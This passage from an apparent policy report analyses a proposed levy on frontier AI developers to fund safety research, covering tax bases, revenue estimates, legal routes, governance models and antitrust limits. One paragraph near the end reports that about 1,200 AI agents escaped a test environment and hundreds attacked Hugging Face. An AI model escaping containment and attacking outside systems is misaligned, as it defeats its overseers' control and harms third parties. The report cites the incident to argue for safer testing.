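The law would have to choose a base for the levy, the quantity on which developers pay. Four possible bases differ in who can measure them and how easily companies and their customers could avoid the levy. The open-weight models in the table are models that anyone can download and run.

| | Revenue | Training compute | Paid tokens | Chips or data-centre electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
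| Who measures it | Accountants and auditors | Developers, with checks by cloud companies | Developers or cloud companies | Chip sellers and customs, or electricity suppliers |
| Who pays first | Developer | Developer | Developer or customer | Chip buyer or data-centre operator |
| Foreign supply | Escapes, unless the levy covers all sales to domestic customers | Escapes if training takes place abroad | Escapes, unless the levy follows the customer's location | Escapes if the data centre is abroad |
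| Open-weight models | Escape if the developer gives them away | Pay when trained, but not when used | Escape if customers run them on their own computers | Pay wherever the levy covers the hardware |
| Internal use | Escapes | Training pays, other uses escape | Escapes | Pays |
| Bundled pricing | Can hide AI revenue in the price of another product | No effect | Can hide the price of tokens | No effect |

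A levy on revenue is the easiest to administer because companies already report revenue, but it would need a single definition because they count it differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a developer paying a 0.5 percent levy would owe 50 cents under Anthropic's method and 40 cents under OpenAI's. Investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI put its annualised revenue at $70 billion, when the company's own figure was about $50 billion (Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*).

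Bundling is harder to deal with, because Google and Microsoft build AI into products that they sold before it existed, and no invoice shows how much of the price pays for the AI. A tax authority could assign part of the price to AI by formula, but companies would dispute every formula. Sanders's bill would make AI revenue visible by requiring companies to separate their AI businesses from everything else, but that is an extreme measure for collecting a levy of half a percent.

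A levy on profits would raise very little at present, because companies that are losing money would not pay it. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion and Anthropic made one of $567 million.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is closer to the source of the danger. A levy on it would also reach developers that give their models away. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether they use it for training, so they could check developers' reports. New York's threshold counts both the original training and later modifications, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. But a developer could train abroad, or halve its payment by getting the same abilities from half the computing, without making the model any safer. The levy's income would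 also be irregular, because a developer might train one huge model this year and none the next.

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Developers already bill many business customers for them. Irwin and colleagues favour a percentage charge on tokens at the point of sale, paid in the country where the customer uses the model, so that a company gains nothing by moving its computers. They want cloud companies to verify the counts and tax authorities to apply a standard rate when a developer reports too few. They concede that neither method works yet. For now, auditors would need access to the models' inner workings, partly because some models produce reasoning that the customer never sees.

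Their version would tax only final consumers, to avoid raising costs for businesses that use AI to make something else. OpenAI says it already gets most of its revenue from business customers, so this exemption would remove much of the tax base. The charge would also miss advertising, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026, and most of developers' computing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites one company's accounts showing that at least 73 percent of its computing costs went on something other than serving paying customers.

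A fixed charge per token, like the surcharge on each unit of gas, would bring another problem because it would become a larger share of the price as the price fell. Suppose a million tokens cost $2 and the charge is 1 cent, or 0.5 percent. If competition drives the price down to 20 cents, the same charge becomes 5 percent. Gas customers never saw prices fall that much, but AI prices can drop quickly.

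A charge on data centres' electricity would cover training, internal use and sales alike, and it would be based on meter readings, which are accurate and hard to dispute. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But data centres also store photographs and process bank payments, and separating AI from these other uses would be difficult. The operator would pay the charge and pass some of it on to the developers who rent its computers. The operator could also avoid the charge by building its next data centre in another state or country.

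A levy on the electricity used by AI data centres would need a much higher rate than one on ordinary electricity customers. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate proposed in 1998 for American electricity research, it would pay $2.9 million. Raising $300 million would take more than 100 data centres of that size, or ten paying about ten times the rate. A charge on AI chips would be simpler to collect, because few companies make them. But developers would pay only when they bought new chips, and hospitals and weather services that had nothing to do with frontier AI would also pay.

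Revenue looks like the best of the four options for a levy meant to raise money rather than discourage training. The levy should cover all sales to American customers, wherever the seller is based, and use New York's computing threshold to exclude companies that do not train frontier models. Companies could still avoid the levy by using their AI internally or, in some cases, by bundling it with other products. These gaps matter less for a research fund than for a tax meant to change behaviour, because the fund needs a steady income and does not need a precise record of every use of AI.

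A levy that used New York's $500 million revenue threshold would need to apply only to revenue above that amount. If it took 0.5 percent of all revenue once a developer crossed the threshold, a developer with $499 million would pay nothing and one with $501 million would pay about $2.5 million, which is more than the $2 million difference in their revenue.

### How much it would raise

The table applies two levy rates to three estimates of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue. The 0.3 percent rate is about the share of revenue that electric utilities spent on research in the mid-1990s, and the 0.5 percent rate shows the effect of a somewhat higher charge.

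| Basis of the estimate | Combined revenue | Levy at 0.3 percent | Levy at 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion for OpenAI, as first reported in September, and $65 billion for Anthropic | $135 billion | $405 million | $675 million |
| OpenAI's corrected $50 billion and the same figure for Anthropic | $115 billion | $345 million | $575 million |
| Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four | $108 billion | $324 million | $539 million |

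The first two rows use run rates, which turn a short period's revenue into an annual figure. Companies' auditors do not check them. CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*, which reported the $70 billion, also warned that the measure can mislead. The third row is firmer but still uncertain. It adds Anthropic's reported $16.96 billion to the $10 billion that an unnamed person gave Bloomberg for OpenAI (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*).

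Even the lowest estimate is more than 30 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised in three years. It is also about 30 times the maximum of $10 million that Congress set aside in fiscal year 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. GRI's $200 million programme of 1992 would cost roughly $470 million today, so a levy of 0.3 to 0.5 percent could support research on a similar scale.

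The amount raised would depend heavily on the timing of payments. If developers paid each year on the previous year's revenue, Anthropic's 2026 payment would be based on the $4.6 billion it earned in 2025. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much that year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. At 0.5 percent, the two companies would have paid about $90 million in 2026, a sixth of the amount implied by their latest quarter. Quarterly payments would keep up with growth but would also fall quickly if AI revenue collapsed.

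The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic earned 89 percent of the revenue among 34 leading AI start-ups, so charging the smaller ones would add little to the total. Google, Microsoft and Meta could add much more, but only if the law solved the bundling problem.

### Who could impose it

Congress could create the levy under its constitutional power to tax. Faivre and Cen point out that unless the law reserves the money for a purpose, the government can spend it on something else. They also note that tax bills can pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules exclude provisions with little bearing on the budget, so Congress might be able to pass the levy this way but need a separate bill for detailed rules on how a research body should work.

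No federal agency could simply copy what FERC did in 1978. The Commerce Department employs the government's AI safety researchers, but it has no power over AI companies' prices.

Congress could, however, let an agency set the rate within limits. It has done this with telephone companies, which must pay part of their interstate and international revenue into the Universal Service Fund. The fund subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, schools and poor households. The Federal Communications Commission adjusts the rate every quarter, and companies may add the cost to customers' bills. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that Congress had given away too much of its taxing power.

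This is a better legal model for AI than the gas surcharge, because telephone companies compete and mostly set their own prices. It also shows how the rate can rise when customers leave the base. As people moved to internet services that did not pay into the fund, the rate on the remaining revenue rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 35 percent in 2025. Ramzanali lists an expansion of the fund among his possible AI taxes.

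Congress could go further and regulate AI developers as public utilities. A commission would then approve their prices and could count the levy among their costs, as state commissions did with EPRI dues. But cost-of-service regulation suits a company with its own territory and equipment that lasts for decades. AI developers sell the same services to the same customers and often cut their prices. A commission could let a developer charge more, but it could not make customers pay the higher price. Pipeline companies had this problem and had to offer discounts.

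A federal charter would be a simpler way to enforce payment. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company operating in the United States to have one, much as banks do. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* does not mention a research levy, but Congress could make payment a condition of the charter. A company that refused to pay, including a foreign company selling to Americans, could then lose the right to do business in the United States. The charter would not help companies recover the cost of the levy from their customers.

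A state could act alone, as New York has with its oversight fee, but a state research levy would be weaker than a federal one. The Constitution limits each state to taxing its fair share of a national company's business, and other states would benefit from the research without paying. Federal law might also interfere with a state levy. In September 2026 senators were discussing a bill that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, so a federal levy is unlikely while he holds office.

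### Why every developer would have to pay

Developers could also set up a levy among themselves without a new law, but that would repeat GRI's mistake of relying on members who could resign.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give $324 million a year between them, each paying 0.3 percent of its revenue. If one left and the budget stayed the same, the other's rate would rise, to 0.81 percent for OpenAI or 0.48 percent for Anthropic. The higher rate would give the remaining company more reason to leave too, which is what FERC feared when two pipelines quit GRI.

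The company that stayed would also find it harder to pass the cost on. The earlier example used a demand elasticity of −1 for AI as a whole. For a single developer it might be −8, because customers can switch to a rival that charges nothing for research. With a supply elasticity of 2, buyers would bear only 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or a fifth, of the levy. On the $1 million contract, the developer would absorb $4,000 of the $5,000 levy instead of $1,667.

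A small charge on everyone would hardly affect this rivalry. With a 0.5 percent levy, OpenAI and Anthropic would each owe $5,000 on a $1 million contract, so neither would gain a price advantage. Both could also afford it. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in the third quarter, or roughly 0.4 percent a day, so the levy would cost it little more than a day's growth. PYMNTS put its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, at 11 percent. Absorbing the whole levy would lower that margin to 10.5 percent. OpenAI would have paid $50 million for the quarter, less than half a percent of its operating loss.

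A levy set as a percentage of revenue would also survive the discounts that ruined the gas charge. If a developer cut the price of the contract from $1 million to $900,000, the levy would fall only from $5,000 to $4,500.

This argument is convincing when all the developers pay the levy, but some companies could avoid it by running a free open-weight model on their own computers. Few customers would switch to save 0.5 percent, but the rate might not stay that low. GRI's charge rose more than twelvefold in its first ten years, and a similar rise would take the AI levy above 6 percent.

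## Spending an AI safety levy

Every year GRI asked FERC to approve its budget and supplied most of the evidence that its research was worth the money. An AI levy would have the same weakness if one body could both propose the budget and judge the results. A 0.5 percent levy would give that body about $539 million a year from OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

### Who should choose the projects

A government agency could represent people who neither build AI nor buy it, but politicians might want to choose the projects themselves. *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards*, by the economist Paul Romer (1993), gives an example from the early 1980s. President Reagan's science adviser put $140 million for a materials research centre into the budget without the usual peer review. Congress insisted on a review, but then funded two projects of its own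 without one, including a $24 million renovation of Columbia University's chemistry building. Research money that Congress assigned directly to chosen recipients grew from $9 million in 1982 to $707 million in 1992.

Politicians can let expert reviewers choose which research to fund, as Britain did with the Alignment Project, though expert review did not guarantee a second round of grants.

An institute run by the developers would understand their technical problems better, as EPRI understood the utilities'. Romer reported that some observers thought EPRI had become less effective, perhaps because it had no competitor for its members' money. He proposed having several boards compete for the money instead. An AI safety institute run this way by developers would have a worse problem than EPRI, because its directors would work for the companies whose models it ought to criticise.

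| | Government agency | Industry-run institute | Competing boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the projects | Officials and expert reviewers | Directors from the developers | Boards that the payers pick |
| What discourages waste | Reviews and audits | Members want results they can use | A poor board loses its funding |
| Main danger for safety research | Politicians favour their own districts | Directors avoid embarrassing questions | Payers favour research that suits them |

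### Romer's competing boards

Romer wanted the government to make every company pay but leave the companies to choose the research. Applied to AI, his scheme would work like this:

1. A group of developers petitions the secretary of commerce, describing research that would help the whole industry but that no company would fund alone.
2. The secretary holds a hearing and decides whether the proposal meets a genuine public need.
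3. All the companies in the industry vote. The law could count votes by company, by sales or by a combination of the two.
4. If enough of them agree, the levy binds everyone, including those who voted no and foreign companies selling in the United States. Romer suggested a maximum of about 2 percent of sales.
5. Each company chooses which research board receives its money. It can divide the money among several boards or start a new one.
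6. The companies vote again from time to time and can end the levy.

At 0.5 percent, Anthropic would owe about $339 million a year and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic might give $200 million to a board that develops safety tests and the rest to one that studies interpretability, and OpenAI might give everything to the first board, but neither could keep the money. The boards would be private non-profits and could fund only work whose results the whole industry could use on equal terms. They could not pay for lobbying or for research inside a contributing company.

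Romer took much of this from American farming. Under a 1937 law, growers of a crop can ask the secretary of agriculture to impose a compulsory charge to fund research or advertising. The secretary typically approves it if two-thirds of the growers vote for it, or if those in favour grow two-thirds of the crop. Growers usually vote again every six years. But each scheme gives all its money to one board, so none has tested Romer's idea of competition between boards.

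A vote could overcome free riding because no firm could stay out while the others paid. In the ten-firm example, each firm would pay $3 million for research worth $8 million to it, so all ten should vote yes.

The economist Zvi Griliches, commenting on Romer's paper, still doubted that firms would tax themselves for the public good. They have even less reason to do so for safety research. Suppose the project is worth only $2 million to each firm but $60 million to the public, because it stops AI models from helping people make weapons. Each firm would pay $3 million for a $2 million benefit, so all ten would vote against a project that costs $30 million and produces $80 million in total benefits. Congress would have to impose a levy for this kind of research without putting it to a company vote.

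Griliches also pointed out that free riding could return when companies chose their boards. Once a company has to pay, it does best to fund whatever helps it most. Suppose a dollar spent on safety tests is worth 27 cents to each of ten firms, or about $2.67 in total, while a dollar spent on one firm's favourite problem is worth 60 cents to that firm and nothing to the others. That firm would fund its favourite problem. Romer's rules would forbid a board to fund research that helped only one company, but he also wanted boards to decide without government second-guessing. A company could probably find a board willing to interpret the rules loosely.

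AI has very few large payers, which makes this worse. If OpenAI and Anthropic funded the same board and its tests embarrassed Anthropic, the board could lose 63 percent of its income. One compromise would let companies direct half their payments and give the other half to an independent panel, which would fund research that the companies neglected. The law would have to keep politicians and developers from controlling appointments to the panel.

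Linda Cohen, who later studied the utilities' research cuts, thought compelling firms to pay might be the only way to sustain cooperative research in a competitive market. Michael Katz, another economist at the discussion, warned that this would involve the government more than Romer expected, because someone would have to decide which firms belonged to each industry. New York's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is one way to decide this for AI, but companies close to the threshold would still have reason to dispute it.

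### What Australian farmers pay for

Australia has 15 rural research and development corporations, which work on crops, livestock, fishing and forestry under a system that dates from a 1989 law. The government collects levies from these industries and passes the research portion to the corporations. Rates vary by product, and grain growers pay 0.99 percent of the value of most crops for research. According to AgriFutures Australia, one of the corporations, each industry decides how to divide its levy between research and other uses such as marketing and disease control.

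Wool growers vote on their levy rate every few years, with votes in proportion to the levy they have paid. In 2018 they cut the rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The vote gives the wool corporation a reason to satisfy growers but makes its income less secure.

The government matches what a corporation spends on eligible research, up to 0.5 percent of the value of the industry's production, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture. The farm magazine AFDJ reports that growers' levies provide A$573.2 million of the roughly A$1.3 billion that the corporations invest each year.

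The corporations claim an eightfold return on this investment, based on an estimate by the government's agricultural economics bureau that each dollar of agricultural research returns almost A$8 to farmers over ten years. The National Farmers' Federation, the main farm lobby, uses the same estimate in its submission to a 2025 government review. But the estimate covers agricultural research in general and doesn't show how much of it farmers would have paid for without a levy. The submission also reports that productivity on grain and livestock farms grew by 2.18 percent a year until 2000 and more slowly afterwards. Drought and other causes may explain the slowdown, so it does not prove that the research failed.

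The main political dispute has been over the government's share. The Productivity Commission, Australia's official economic advisory body, found that taxpayers paid too much for research that mainly helped particular industries and that broader rural research got too little attention. It also found that the matching money gave farmers no incentive to invest more over time.

Take an industry that produces A$1 billion a year and raises A$5 million for research. The government adds A$5 million, its maximum. If farmers raise another A$1 million, the government adds nothing. In *Rural Research and Development Corporations*, the commission proposed halving the maximum over ten years and paying 20 cents for each dollar that farmers raised beyond it. The government would then contribute:

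A$2.5 million + (A$2.5 million × 0.20) = A$3 million

The next A$1 million from farmers would bring another A$200,000. The commission also wanted a separate, government-funded corporation for broader rural research. In June 2011 the government refused to reduce the maximum. In a strategy for the corporations, Dunstan, Galloway and colleagues (2025) wrote that the levy system faces growing scrutiny from both farmers and a government short of revenue.

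Farm levies show that compulsory payments for research can last for decades. They are weaker evidence of how a levy would work among close rivals. Wheat growers sell into a huge market, so one loses very little when a neighbour plants a better variety, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. The commission's complaint about broader research probably applies even more strongly to AI, where most of the people a safety method protects may not be the developer's customers.

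American farm levies have also faced constitutional challenges. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a compulsory charge on mushroom growers because it mainly paid for advertising that some of them did not want to support. An AI levy that paid only for research would be less vulnerable to such a challenge than one that also paid for publicity.

### What a research institute needs besides money

An AI safety institute would need to study models before their release, while developers could still use its findings to change them. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust worries may have limited OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests in 2025 to models they had already released. Some projects would also need access to a model's internal workings or its training, which most academics lack.

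The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host in September 2026 offer one model for giving researchers access. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the evaluators to have continuing access to a company's systems and training, as an employee would. A levy law could require developers to give researchers similar access. Running the experiments on the developer's own computers would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer could watch the work and might delay experiments it disliked.

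Even a well-funded institute would have limited computing power. Half of a $539 million annual budget would give it about $270 million a year to spend on computing. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure every five or six days in the first half of 2026. The institute could run many experiments on existing models but could not train a competing frontier model.

Developers could pay part of the levy in computing time, but the law would have to value it at cost. Suppose a company charges customers $100 million for computing that costs it $60 million to provide. If it could count the full price towards its levy, it would save $40 million by paying with spare capacity instead of cash.

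Hiring could be harder still. Like Resolution, the institute would have to compete with developers' pay, and it would hire some of its staff away from their safety teams. Training would add more researchers. Romer imagined boards that paid for graduate fellowships, and Australia's wool corporation has used levy money to train shearers and wool handlers. But a new doctoral student needs several years to become an independent researcher.

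The institute would also have to handle dangerous findings. Romer wanted boards to make all their activities public, but it would be unwise to publish a new jailbreak right away. The institute could warn affected developers and the government first, then publish after a fixed period. Software security researchers often allow 90 days. Some faults in AI models may take longer to fix, but too many exceptions to the deadline would let companies hide embarrassing results.

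Experiments can be dangerous too. Holland & Knight describes how about 1,200 AI agents, most running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment in July 2026. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An institute that tested such agents would need strong barriers between its experiments and the internet. Leaving each developer's model where it was would also be safer than gathering copies of several in one place, where a single theft could expose them all.

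### How competition could weaken the research

A developer could pay the full levy and still keep its best safety methods to itself. The law could require the developer to give the institute any method it relied on to claim that a model was safe. But the developer would know much more than the regulator about what it had left out, and a written description might not be enough to teach the skill needed to make the method work. Forced sharing could also discourage invention. Romer made the general point that an idea does most good when everyone can use it, but its inventor may need some control over it to justify the cost of developing it.

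The levy could also replace safety research that developers already do. If a company replaces a fraction k of its levy L by cutting its own safety budget, total spending rises by only:

(1 − k) × L

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on its own safety research and owes a levy of $30 million. If it cuts its own budget by $18 million, k is 0.6 and total safety spending rises by only $12 million. Even if it cut the full $30 million, other companies could still benefit from the shared research. But a long-term study at an institute would be a poor replacement for urgent checks on a model the company was about to release.

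Congress could forbid developers to cut their own safety spending below its previous level. But AI revenue is growing so quickly that a minimum fixed in dollars would soon be small relative to revenue. If a company's revenue grew by 47 percent every quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026, the minimum would fall to about a fifth of its original share of revenue within a year. A minimum set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this, but companies could meet it by relabelling other work as safety research. Romer expected companies to respond to research tax credits in the same way, by learning to call more of their spending research.

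Companies may also steer the fund towards work that improves their products, such as making AI agents more reliable. A grants committee made up mostly of independent scientists could ask whether a company would have paid for a project anyway, and reserve some money for work that mainly protects other people. But the committee would have to guess what companies planned to fund, and companies would have reason to say they planned to fund nothing. Excluding everyone with ties to developers would also remove many of the people who understand the models best.

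Finally, a developer may treat the levy as proof that it has done enough for safety. After an accident, it could tell a court or the public that it had paid millions of dollars for research. The law could state that payment is no defence against a claim for damages and does not reduce any other safety duty, but politicians might still feel less pressure to act. Developers might also demand some protection from lawsuits in return for supporting the levy. They would be in a strong position to get that protection if they had a vote on the levy, as under Romer's scheme.

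### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering the reasons for them. For most others, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, a test called the "rule of reason". People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can normally sue for three times their loss.

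The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, which updated a 1984 law, reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that this protection is automatic, but that companies must notify the government to be protected from triple damages. They have 90 days after signing their agreement to do so. If they met that deadline and customers later proved that the project had illegally cost them $10 million, the customers could recover $10 million plus interest and legal costs, rather than $30 million.

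The act would cover a joint project to develop a test for deception in AI models, but not an agreement to set prices or divide up customers. With a narrow exception for protecting confidential information, it also would not cover an agreement that required companies to share inventions from outside the project or to carry out other research. If developers privately agreed to reveal their best safety methods or maintain their own safety budgets, the act would therefore not protect those promises. They might still be legal, but a court would judge them under ordinary antitrust law.

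An agreement to slow AI development would be much riskier, because it would limit what the companies offered their customers. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some conversations about safety. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that on 18 September AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development. The subscribers cite executives' public support for Amodei's proposal. That support doesn't prove there was an agreement, but the case shows why company lawyers are careful.

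Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He feared they were trying to protect themselves from new competitors. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in the Indian Express, also reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver. OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

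Current and former officials agree that much of this work is legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. In a 2014 statement, the government also assured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement did not cover agreements about when to release a product or how capable to make it.

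Even so, Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival developers directly. The government made this worse in December 2024 by withdrawing its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) says the guidelines had included a "safety zone" for joint research. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on new guidance.

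Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The department relaunched this service in July 2026, but the following month it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A developer could therefore get some reassurance before joining a research project, but the department could later withdraw it.

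Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI safety, though many wanted clearer guidance. One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept out competitors. A shared institute could do similar harm if it gave its largest members early warning of dangerous faults and left smaller developers exposed. Warning every developer that could keep the information secure would reduce this risk, but someone would have to decide which developers qualified.

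A levy imposed by Congress would avoid part of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying a law rather than agreeing among themselves to pay. The same law could require them to give researchers access to their models and to maintain their own safety spending. The law would need to state these duties explicitly, since the existing research act would not protect a private agreement covering everything the institute needed.
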